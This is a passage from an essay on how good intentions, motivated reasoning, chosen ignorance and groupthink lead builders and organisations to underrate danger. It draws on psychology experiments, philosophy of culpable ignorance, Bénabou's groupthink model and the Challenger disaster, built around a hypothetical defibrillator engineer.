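| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

When Joan says she was trying to save lives, she is talking about her desires. But a person's beliefs mattered about three times as much as their desires when participants judged wrongness, and nearly four times as much when they judged blame. Cushman's example is that if I serve a guest a cake I believe is poisonous, I do wrong even if I have no wish to hurt him. Participants also gave a little blame to people who neither wanted nor expected the harm they caused. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct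 morality*, describes the idea that we condemn only intentional harm as just the beginning of a theory.

If the inquiry judges Joan as these participants judged Jenny, "I didn't think it would happen" will help her much more than "I didn't want it to happen". That gives builders a reason not to find out whether harm is likely. Cushman's stories can't show how people judge someone who deliberately avoided finding out, because he told participants what Jenny believed.

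In real cases people have to guess what someone was thinking, and the outcome can affect the guess. In the review *Mental states*, Kupfer et al. (2026) describe this as "backwards inference" from what happened to the person's state of mind. After the fall, investigators may decide that Joan must have known the vests were faulty. If nobody had fallen, they might have taken her waiver for sound judgement.

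### When ignorance is no excuse

Suppose Joan truly believed that the bench had caused both firings. Whether this excuses her depends on how she came to believe it. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He didn't know of the danger because he hadn't read the issue of his medical journal that described it. Smith distinguishes the act done in ignorance from the earlier failure that caused the ignorance, which she calls the benighting act. Few people would deny that the doctor should have kept up with his reading. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the blindness, since he was doing his best for the baby given what he believed. If he is to blame only for the unread journal, then he is no worse than a colleague who also skipped that issue but never happened to treat a premature baby.

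Joan's benighting act was to stop reading the maintenance log when she found a loose cable. Gideon Rosen, writing in the early 2000s, would doubt that we can blame her even for that. His argument works backwards:

1. Joan is to blame for a waiver that she thought was right only if she is to blame for thinking so.
2. She is to blame for thinking so only if it resulted from some earlier act or omission for which she was to blame, such as closing the log.
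3. If she thought it was fine to close the log, the same question arises about that belief, and so on into her past.
4. The search can end only at a moment when she knew she ought to do something and didn't do it.

Such moments may well occur. But they look much like moments when a tired person talks herself into thinking a duty doesn't matter, and even she may not be able to tell which one she had. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that someone is to blame.

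William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, even if they never knowingly did wrong, as long as we could reasonably have expected better of them. On his view, Joan's twenty years of experience count against her because they gave her plenty of chances to learn how often the first explanation is wrong. His view fits the law of negligence better than Rosen's, since a negligent person by definition did not notice the risk. Rosen could answer that legislators have other reasons to penalise carelessness, such as discouraging it.

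### From blame to danger

If Rosen is right and Joan is blameless, her vests still misfire just as often, so a builder can't conclude from "I am not to blame" that "my project needs less scrutiny." An engineer may even be blameless because nobody could have spotted the danger with the tests they had, in which case her project needed more scrutiny than it got.

The best reply is that a builder who dreads hurting patients will look harder for faults, so her report that she found none is stronger evidence that there are none. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the vests are faulty, and that an indifferent engineer would find a real fault 50 per cent of the time and a caring one 80 per cent of the time. A report of no fault would then lower the chance of a fault to 33 per cent if it came from the indifferent engineer, and to 17 per cent if it came from the caring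 one.

So it's reasonable to trust people more when they mean well, but a 17 per cent chance of selling a faulty defibrillator is still a good reason to run the test again. Motives matter here only as a clue to how hard the engineer looked for faults, which other people can often check directly. Once the inquiry knows that Joan never opened the two vests that fired, her concern for patients adds hardly any evidence about whether the vests were faulty. Outsiders can rely on motives as a clue only if they can tell caring engineers from indifferent ones who say they care, and if the caring engineers' good intentions usually lead to careful work.

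People tend to be too confident about that last step. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, explain that people who predict their own behaviour put too much weight on their current intentions and too little on obstacles and competing demands. Joan may sincerely intend to repeat any test that gives an odd result, but not foresee that one will come six weeks before the launch.

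### Credit for one's own intentions

People seem to allow for the gap between intention and conduct when they think about others. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes an experiment by Epley and Dunning in which students predicted how much they and their peers would give to a campus charity drive. They overestimated their own gifts and were more accurate about their peers'. They had based the predictions about themselves on their good intentions, and those about their peers on how much people usually give.

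*Actions, intentions, and self-assessment* (Kruger and Gilovich, 2004) reports five studies of this difference. In the first two, participants were more likely to give themselves credit for their intentions than to give other people credit for theirs. In the other three, this led them to rate themselves more favourably than they rated others. In one design, which Pronin describes, some participants said how much an observer would need to consider their intentions to judge how friendly or open-minded they were, while others answered the same question about someone they knew. Participants thought their own intentions deserved more weight. This can be reasonable, because people have better information about their own intentions, but it becomes a mistake when they treat an intention as if they had already acted on it.

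Pronin tested whether the same habit makes people optimistic about risk. She had 97 students estimate the chances of good and bad events, such as living past 80 or being fired, relative to their peers. Some estimated their own chances and others those of a student they knew. On a scale where zero meant the same chances as their peers, students averaged 2.85 on the optimistic side for themselves and 2.02 for the other student. Those who rated themselves also gave more weight to intentions and desires in determining what would happen (6.05 out of 7, against 5.13) and less to the usual rate of such events among their peers (2.22, against 2.94). Students who gave more weight to intentions tended to be more optimistic, with a correlation of 0.39.

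This is the self-judgement experiment that comes closest to the claim that good intentions lower people's estimates of danger. But the students explained their forecasts only after making them, so they may have been defending optimism that had another source. A student's intentions also affect whether she gets fired, while Joan's have no effect on a capacitor already inside the vest.

### Looking inward for bias

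A conscientious builder might ask herself whether wanting to launch has biased how she interpreted a test. Experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that she will usually conclude it hasn't, whether or not that is true.

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate their susceptibility to eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. To test whether they just thought Stanford students reason better than most Americans, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The difference was smaller, but these students still rated themselves as less susceptible (5.05 against 5.85).

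In a second study, 91 students rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how they thought objective measures would rate them. Of the 79, only 24 per cent accepted that they had been too generous, while 63 per cent stood by their ratings and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest. About half of any group is above its middle, so some of the 60 students who stood by their ratings or thought them too modest were presumably right, but probably not all of them, since they made up about two-thirds of the 91.

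Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, argue that people look for bias in different places when they judge themselves and when they judge others. In an experiment described in Pronin's later chapter, test-takers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, learned that they had done badly, and thought aloud into a tape recorder about whether the test was valid. Observers rated test-takers as more biased the more harshly they judged the test (a correlation of 0.48). The test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly related to their harshness (0.17). They had apparently consulted their thoughts instead, and only 3 of the 27 had voiced a thought that showed any awareness of bias. With so few people, the true correlation for test-takers could be much higher than 0.17, but a similar experiment on self-ratings produced the same pattern.

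Half of the observers heard the recordings, which made no difference to how biased they thought the test-takers were. Joan's colleagues might be just as unmoved by a sincere account of her reasoning. They could also be wrong about her. The scores in the experiment were false, so a test-taker who called the test invalid had a point, whatever her motive.

Another of Pronin's experiments suggests that people look for feelings such as irritation when they search their own minds for bias. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20 per cent from the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern states. Nearly all opposed it, but those from the north-east were also irritated by it and took their irritation as a sign of bias. The experimenter told some students that the questionnaire's purple paper had been annoying people. North-eastern students who heard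 this could blame the paper for their irritation, and they rated themselves as less biased than other north-eastern students did.

If people detect bias by noticing a feeling of that kind, a builder with a good purpose may be less able to notice her own bias than one who wants a bonus. She has learned to watch for greed in herself, but a wish to get a life-saving device to patients feels like concern for them. That concern is real, but it also makes her too quick to accept the loose cable as an explanation. This is a guess, since the people in these experiments had no noble reason to be biased.

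The blind spot has replicated well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance, then repeated the classmate survey and the trait ratings with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, and the effect (d = 1.00) was about as large as in the original (0.86). After reading about the tendency to overrate oneself, 79 per cent of one sample and 82 per cent of another denied that it had affected their ratings. These figures include any participants who had not rated themselves above average and so had nothing to correct.

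One of the original findings did not replicate. Pronin and colleagues had found no gap for faults that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination, and inferred that the blind spot arises because people cannot observe their own biases. In the larger samples, people also thought they had fewer of these faults than others (d = 0.34). Vanity may therefore explain part of the blind spot, although the gap was still wider for biases. FORRT's online atlas of psychology replications records the result as "mixed". Chandrashekar and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in which people thought aloud, so the evidence that the blind spot exists is stronger than the evidence for Pronin and Kugler's explanation of it.

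Ability and training don't seem to protect people much from this blind spot. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2012 study by West and others that found that people with higher cognitive ability didn't have smaller blind spots. They also cite work by Dana and Loewenstein on doctors, who think that gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues but not themselves.

Pronin and Kugler found that the blind spot disappeared in students who had just read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, while students who had read about something else still did. But the researchers measured only the students' self-ratings, not whether they had become less biased. Joan could read the same article, agree that she is probably as biased as anyone, and still sign the waiver.

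## How does wanting a project to be good change estimates of its risk?

People who want a project to be safe tend to judge evidence of danger more strictly than evidence of safety, which can lower their estimate of the risk even when they are being honest. Experiments have shown this most clearly in people who stood to gain money or were arguing for one side. There is less evidence about people who mainly want to help others, the results are more mixed, and few of them concern physical danger.

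People need a seemingly reasonable case for the conclusion they want, and in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* Kunda proposed that they build it by searching their memories for beliefs and rules that support that conclusion. They feel objective because the case may be sound given what they recalled, and they don't notice that they used only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have argued the opposite.

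According to Epley and Gilovich, people ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like and whether they *must* believe one they dislike. A little supporting evidence is enough for them to decide that they can, one flaw in the evidence is enough for them to decide that they don't have to, and most real tests supply both.

Joan tested 200 of her defibrillator vests, and 198 ran for 1,000 hours without misfiring, so she concludes that she can believe they are safe. The other two misfired, but the test bench had a loose cable, so she concludes that she doesn't have to believe those vests were at fault. Neither conclusion is foolish. But a bench bad enough to explain two false firings may also have given unreliable results for the other 198 vests, and she doesn't want to look into that.

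Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed people using the two standards in a 1992 experiment with a fake medical test. Participants wetted a strip of paper with saliva to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who believed they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

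People bias their results if they repeat a test only when they dislike the outcome, though repeating tests is usually good practice. Suppose a test raises the alarm for two in three faulty designs and for one in three sound ones. If an engineer repeats every alarming test once and counts only the second result, a faulty design will pass 56 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent, so anyone who sees only the final result will trust a pass too much.

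What people want can also affect how much evidence they think is enough. In an experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda, participants decided how many athletic competitions they would need to watch before predicting the final rankings. Only those who expected watching to be hard work used the principle that several results predict better than one, which let them conclude that a small sample was enough. Kunda concedes that they may instead have thought harder about the problem. Still, Joan's repeat run would take six weeks, so she has a similar reason to decide that 200 vests are enough.

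Wishes could affect what people remember, what they look for and how they judge what they find. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), the effect on memory is small and varies between studies. People prefer to look for welcome information, but they sometimes seek out unwelcome information to argue with it. The evidence is clearest for an effect on how people judge information, especially when it is ambiguous.

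### How a small bias changes an estimate

Imagine a reviewer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a device has a dangerous fault. She then gets eight independent test results, four alarming and four reassuring. Each alarming result is twice as likely if the fault exists, and each reassuring result is twice as likely if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, she should double the odds for each alarming result and halve them for each reassuring one. These changes cancel out, so her estimate should still be 10 per cent.

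Now suppose she looks for flaws in the alarming results, finds them in two, and discards both. Two doublings and four halvings remain, which bring the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7 per cent.

| What the reviewer counts | Odds of a fault | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| All eight results | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| All but two alarming results | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Only the four reassuring results | 1 to 144 | 0.7% |
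| All but two reassuring results | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The last row shows the estimate that a reviewer who dreaded the device might reach with the same method. The two biased reviewers' final estimates would differ by a factor of more than ten, although both started from the same estimate and discarded only two results each.

The reviewer may have had good reasons to discard those two results, but she was wrong to look for flaws only in the alarming ones. If half of all test results have a flaw that a determined critic could find, a search through all eight would remove two alarming results and two reassuring ones, and leave her estimate at 10 per cent.

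She could also reach 2.7 per cent without discarding anything. If she treats each alarming result as slightly weaker than it is, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, the four together multiply the odds by 4 instead of 16. This is harder for anyone else to catch, because she can truthfully say she considered all the evidence. If her company requires more testing whenever the estimated chance of a fault exceeds 5 per cent, either method would let her skip the extra tests.

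### Two sides of the same case file

Some of the best evidence that having a stake changes people's estimates comes from mock lawsuits. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of participants the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000. On average, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,500 more than the drivers when participants learned their roles before reading the file, and about $7,000 more when they learned them afterward.

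In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case with 98 business students. In the 26 pairs that only read the file and negotiated, the gap was $21,783, more than two-thirds of the judge's actual award of $30,560. Nine of these pairs failed to settle, even though each side lost $5,000 in mock legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a group that size, and only one pair failed to settle.

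The students who made lists had no more information than the others. They seem to have known about the weaknesses, or been able to find them, but not to have given them much weight until they had to write them down. Just telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier experiments. Participants in those experiments expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves, much as the bias blind spot would predict.

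These were students playing for small stakes, and there is only weak evidence that professionals do better. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a study of 2,000 Californian civil trials in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs won less at trial than they had been offered in a settlement. More experienced lawyers made as many such errors as others. But turning down an offer can be a reasonable gamble that fails, so these figures alone don't show how many of the lawyers were biased.

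Listing weaknesses may also work less well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to one side of a case or the other. The exercise reduced bias in the students' predictions of the judge's ruling but not in their judgements of what would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which the exercise did not reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers working on their actual cases. The researchers who ran that study suggested that people resist correction more when they have invested more in the outcome, which may apply to Joan, who has invested six years.

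Engel and Glöckner offered students 100 euros in 2012 for accurately predicting a court's ruling in a simulated criminal case. The money didn't reduce the bias between those who played the prosecutor and those who played defence counsel. This makes it less likely that the students in the mock lawsuits were biased only because a dollar was too small a reward for them to try hard to be right.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, studied a role closer to that of a safety reviewer. Participants estimated the value of a company from identical information, some as its buyer or seller and others as auditors for one side. The auditors gave both a public and a private valuation, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Even the private valuations leaned towards the auditors' clients, whom they had known only for the length of an experiment. In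 a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article on this research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that private estimates by the sellers' auditors averaged 30 per cent more than those by the buyers' auditors. If the auditors had only been flattering their clients, the two sides' private estimates should have agreed, so the auditors seem to have believed their own valuations.

### Could it be ordinary updating?

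Sceptics reply that much of what looks like wishful thinking is correct Bayesian updating from different starting beliefs. Suppose a test bench has a 5 per cent chance of being broken. A broken bench always reports a misfire, while a working one reports a misfire only if the vest is faulty. Joan has seen six years of good results and puts the chance of a fault at 1 per cent, while an outsider puts it at 50 per cent. If the bench then reports a misfire, Joan should be 84 per cent sure that the bench is broken, and the outsider only about 10 per cent sure. Joan can blame the bench without being wishful, because she had better reasons than the outsider to think that the vest was sound.

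By the same rule, Joan should raise her estimate of a fault from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. That is a good reason to suspect the bench and repeat the test, but it doesn't justify her decision to stop there.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, make a similar point about climate change. Someone who only wants to know the truth may still discount a study they don't find credible. But people's beliefs usually match their wishes. Political partisans tend both to believe that their party's policies work and to want them to work, so when they put more trust in studies that agree with them, we can't tell whether the belief or the wish is responsible.

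An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) has this weakness. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side criticised the methods of the study it disagreed with, then became more extreme in its views. Kunda points out that people may simply have found that study less plausible because of what they already believed. She also notes that participants on both sides moved towards the conclusion of the first study they read, before they saw any criticisms of it.

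Other researchers have found ways to separate wishes from beliefs. The simplest is to assign the wish at random, as in the mock lawsuits, so that plaintiffs and defendants start with the same beliefs on average. Random assignment doesn't prove that wanting to win caused the bias, though, because people who play the motorcyclist may pay more attention to the motorcyclist's arguments just because that is their job. This may not matter much to a company deciding who should review its products, since an engineer whose job is to get a vest approved would have a biased estimate either way.

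In an experiment published in 1987, Kunda found that people were less convinced by a health warning when it seriously threatened them. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. A general belief among heavy consumers that caffeine is harmless wouldn't explain this, because men who consumed a lot were no less convinced than men who consumed little. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risks as mild.

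Celniker and Ditto (2024), whose experiment Hutmacher and colleagues describe, measured the effects of prior beliefs and wishes separately. They asked people whether a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study of it. Some participants knew the study's results and others did not. Both prior beliefs and wishes biased the judgements. One objection is that people may have come to believe the policy worked because they wanted it to. The same objection applies to Joan's 1 per cent if she spent six years giving good results the benefit of the doubt.

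A neater design comes from the economist Michael Thaler, in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). It works like this:

1. A participant guesses some politically charged figure, such as a crime rate, choosing a number that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. She gets a message saying that the true figure is higher than her guess, or that it is lower. The message comes from a source that is either always right or always wrong.
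3. She estimates how likely it is that the source is the truthful one.

The participant thought the figure was as likely to be higher as lower than her estimate, so either kind of source was equally likely to send her this message. She therefore learned nothing from it about which kind of source she had, whatever her prior beliefs were. Participants nevertheless trusted the source more when its message suited their political party, which differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain.

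The sceptics are therefore right about many individual studies, but not about the whole literature. Their argument is strongest in cases like Joan's, where the person who wants the product to be safe also knows the most about it, and nobody assigned that wish at random. An outsider can't tell from her low estimate alone whether it reflects her knowledge or her hopes.

### Not finding out

People can also protect a conclusion by not asking a question. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two ways of sharing money. Option A gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B gave each $5. About three-quarters picked B.

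Other choosers saw only their own payments, $6 for A or $5 for B. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as in the first version or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but about 44 per cent never did. When the payments were the same as in the first version, fewer than four in ten choosers picked the fair option, whether or not they had clicked. Many people who would have shared if they knew the consequences seem to have preferred not to know.

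The experiment had only a few dozen choosers, so its result might have been a fluke, but later experiments had similar results. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. When people could avoid the information, they acted generously 15.6 percentage points less often than when they received it automatically.

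Not all of the 40 per cent were looking for an excuse. Some may have been inattentive, or planned to take the larger sum whatever it did to the other person. But Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to look were more generous, by 7 points, than people who received the information whether they wanted it or not. This suggests looking is partly a sign of caring. If so, Joan's colleagues can infer something about her motives from her decision not to open the two vests that fired, even if she might not say it or know it herself.

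Uncertainty can serve as an excuse even when people have all the facts. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Christine Exley (2016) measured how much money for the American Red Cross each participant valued as highly as $10 for themselves. She then offered lotteries that paid either the participant or the charity, with some chance of paying nothing. When participants did not have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they reacted to both kinds of risk in about the same way. When they did have to choose, the risk that the charity would get nothing bothered them more, and the risk to their own money bothered them less.

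People can excuse a risk without changing their estimate of it. Exley told her participants the exact probabilities, so they couldn't have misjudged the chances, but they changed how much weight they gave them. Something similar could happen after an honest safety test. Two engineers could agree that the chance of a fault is 3 per cent, and the one who wants to launch could still call it negligible.

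### When the wish is to help someone else

Most of these participants wanted something for themselves, or were paid to take a side. A person who wants to save lives may have a stronger reason to find out the truth. Kunda reviews experiments by Kruglanski and Freund in which people relied less on stereotypes and first impressions when they wanted to be accurate. The researchers created that wish partly by telling participants that their judgement would affect another person's life. On this evidence, someone who keeps the cardiac patients in mind would probably read a test log more carefully.

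People can read evidence carefully and still be biased. When Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto gave people arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21, those who cared most about the issue thought about the arguments more thoroughly but also found more fault with the side they opposed. They had stronger opinions to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that caring made them biased, but it shows that thorough thinking and bias can go together. A passionate engineer might write the longest report on a project and still underrate its faults.

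In another set of experiments, Thaler tested whether wishing for a better world is enough on its own to distort judgement. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, more than 1,500 participants judged messages about matters such as cancer survival and infant mortality. They didn't trust good news more than bad, even though nearly everyone would like more people to survive cancer. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as the ones he found for politics and for people's opinions of their own performance.

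This is only partly reassuring for well-meaning builders, because Thaler's participants had not treated the cancer patients or staked a career on a cure. Joan wants patients to live, but she also wants to be the person whose vest saved them. That second wish is about her own performance, and Thaler did find bias in people's beliefs about their performance. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly think that motivated reasoning probably depends on how central a belief is to a person's identity, though they want more research on this. A noble purpose may therefore bias people more through pride in being the one who helps than through concern for others.

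Some people may also think that a good purpose justifies believing more than the evidence supports. In *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo found that participants demanded less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs, such as a friend's innocence, than for morally risky ones. It isn't obvious which kind Joan's belief is. To sign the waiver, she has to believe both that the vest will save lives, which sounds beneficial, and that it doesn't need another test, which sounds risky. People who wanted her to be careful would do well to ask her whether the vest needs another test.

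*The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, a 2015 paper by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, tested how often people lie for their own gain, for someone else's, or for both. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. Only matching numbers earned money. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but when both players profited, they reported a match about 82 per cent of the time. The figure was about 55 per cent when people played alone for themselves, and about 42 per cent when a lie could help only the other player. The experiment is separate from several well-known dishonesty studies by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. Critics have challenged the data behind those studies, and both researchers deny fabricating data.

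People lied to benefit someone else, but less than they did to benefit themselves, and they lied most when a lie benefited both. Builders are often in that last position, since the launch that helps patients also earns them a bonus. But the players knew what they had rolled, so the experiment measured what they were willing to report, and Joan could report a false number without believing it.

### How little of this concerns physical danger

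The participants in these experiments mostly estimated court awards, company values and political statistics, or divided small sums of money. The caffeine and saliva experiments concerned health, but the danger was to the participants themselves, and they were not asked to estimate the probability of an accident.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson gave people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their ratings of its risk, although the text hadn't mentioned risk. The researchers proposed that people consult their general feeling about a technology, so anything that improves the feeling makes the technology seem safer. If builders do the same, thinking about how many lives a product will save could make it seem less likely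 to malfunction.

Greater benefit doesn't logically imply lower risk. A more sensitive vest might both catch more cardiac arrests and give more needless shocks. But the participants were laypeople giving general ratings, whereas Joan has test data that should anchor her estimate. The participants may also have reasonably guessed that useful technologies get more safety work.

In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists in industry judged chemicals to be less dangerous than toxicologists at universities did. This difference matches their employers' interests, but the toxicologists were not randomly assigned to their jobs. People who think chemicals are safe may be more willing to work for a chemical company, and people who work there may know more about its precautions. The survey fits these explanations as well as it fits motivated reasoning.

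A better test would borrow the design of the mock lawsuits. Researchers could give engineers the same log of vest failures and randomly assign them a bonus for a launch, a role helping patients waiting for the vest, or no stake. The engineers would estimate the chance of a misfire, with a reward for accuracy, and the researchers could check their answers against a longer test. The experiment could show separately how much a selfish stake and a benevolent one shift an estimate of physical danger.

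Hutmacher and colleagues note that reality limits motivated reasoning, because people who believe only what they like soon run into trouble. Someone who overrates his running, for example, will lose races. This limit is weaker for catastrophic risks. A reviewer who puts a 10 per cent danger at 2.7 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing go wrong. If she makes the same mistake on ten separate projects, there is still about a 35 per cent chance that none of them fails, and her record will look excellent.

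## How do whole organisations come to underrate a danger?

Asking many clever people about a danger helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the defibrillator vest has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, and 25 engineers at Joan's company each estimate that chance. If their errors are independent and typically about 5 percentage points, the average of their estimates will usually be off by about 1 point. But if all 25 want the launch, and this lowers each estimate by 4 points, the average will be about 6 per cent. Asking another 200 engineers who also want it would leave the average at about 6 per cent and make the company more confident in that figure.

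The mock lawsuits showed how easily people in the same role develop the same bias. Colleagues can also adopt one another's errors or rely on the same incomplete reports. Some people work at the company because the danger never worried them.

### When denial spreads

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" to describe how groups made policy decisions that ended in disaster, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He listed a group's belief in its own inherent morality as one of the symptoms. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models when one person's wishful thinking makes colleagues more prone to it.

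In the model, each member of a group decides whether to press on with a joint project or hold back. If Joan is one of them, her eventual payoff is

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

- e is 1 if Joan presses on and 0 if she holds back.
- ē is the average of her colleagues' choices, so it is 1 if they all press on.
- α is the share of her payoff that depends on her own choice. The rest, 1 − α, depends on her colleagues.
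- θ is the value of pressing on. It is high (θH) if the news about the project is good and low (θL) if the news is bad, and θL can be negative.

Everyone first sees the same news, which is good with probability q. If it is bad, Joan can accept it or explain it away until she remembers it as good. She is tempted to deny bad news because she has to wait for the result, and hope is more pleasant than dread. Her total is therefore the payoff she finally gets, plus s times the payoff she expects while waiting, minus a cost c if she presses on. Bénabou also discounts later payoffs and gives denial a small cost, but the example below works without either.

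In this example, a fifth of Joan's payoff depends on her own choice (α = 0.2), and s is 0.25. Pressing on costs 1 in effort and is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news. Good news had an 80 per cent chance, but the news turns out to be bad. Joan's total payoff now depends on how her colleagues react to it.

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Joan accepts it | 0 | −10 |
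| Joan denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues accept the news, they all hold back, and Joan gets 0 by doing the same. If she alone denied it, she would lose 1 in effort and 2 through her own work, for a total of 3. Enjoying the hope of a gain of 10 in the meantime would be worth only 2.5 to her, so she faces the facts.

If her colleagues deny the news, their work will cost her 8 whatever she does. Accepting the news means dreading that loss as well, which costs her another 2. Denying it still costs her 1 in effort and 2 through her own work, but she swaps the dread for a hope worth 1.5, and comes out slightly ahead. (Her hope is fainter this time because a habitual denier knows that her good news may be bad news she has explained away. She can't be more than 80 per cent sure of it.)

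So denial costs Joan 3 in either case, but it is worth 2.5 to her among realists and 3.5 among deniers, because the deniers have given her something to dread. Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. The same people with the same facts can settle into shared realism, where everyone gets 0, or shared denial, where everyone gets −9.5, and nobody gains by changing their mind alone. Both outcomes can last, for some values of s, if

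(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the harm Joan suffers from her colleagues' denial. In the example it is 8, the left-hand side is 4, and both outcomes can last if s is between about 0.21 and 0.3.

Denial spreads in this way only if carrying on after bad news does harm. If carrying on still does some good (θL is above zero), colleagues who ignore the bad news improve Joan's prospects, so she has less to dread and less reason to ignore it herself. Bénabou gives morale in team sports as an example of such useful optimism. Joan's payoff must also depend heavily on her colleagues. If half of it depended on her own choice, she would accept the bad news whatever they did. Denial should therefore spread most easily in close groups whose members find it hard to leave. It should also spread down the hierarchy, because Joan can lose her job through a director's mistakes, but her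 own have little effect on the director.

This is a theory of how denial could spread, and Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. He does cite a suggestive study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely than property lawyers or analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the market. The managers would hardly have done that if they had known prices would collapse. But they may already have believed in rising prices when they took the job, rather than picking up the belief from colleagues.

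### The *Challenger* launch

Bénabou assumes that everyone sees the same news, but at NASA very few people saw all of it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. Under the managers' estimate, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

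Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines, NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and an outside consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. They may have known the engines best, but they also had the most reason to think well of them.

Feynman described how officials treated a warning sign as evidence of safety. On an earlier shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. He thought managors had either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect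 their funding or sincerely believed in it because they had lost touch with their engineers, but he did not say which.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the accident suspecting the managers. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". The records in the National Archives changed her mind. As Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains, the managers had followed NASA's rules, including the ones that the inquiry accused them of breaking. She calls what went wrong the normalisation of deviance. At NASA it went roughly like this:

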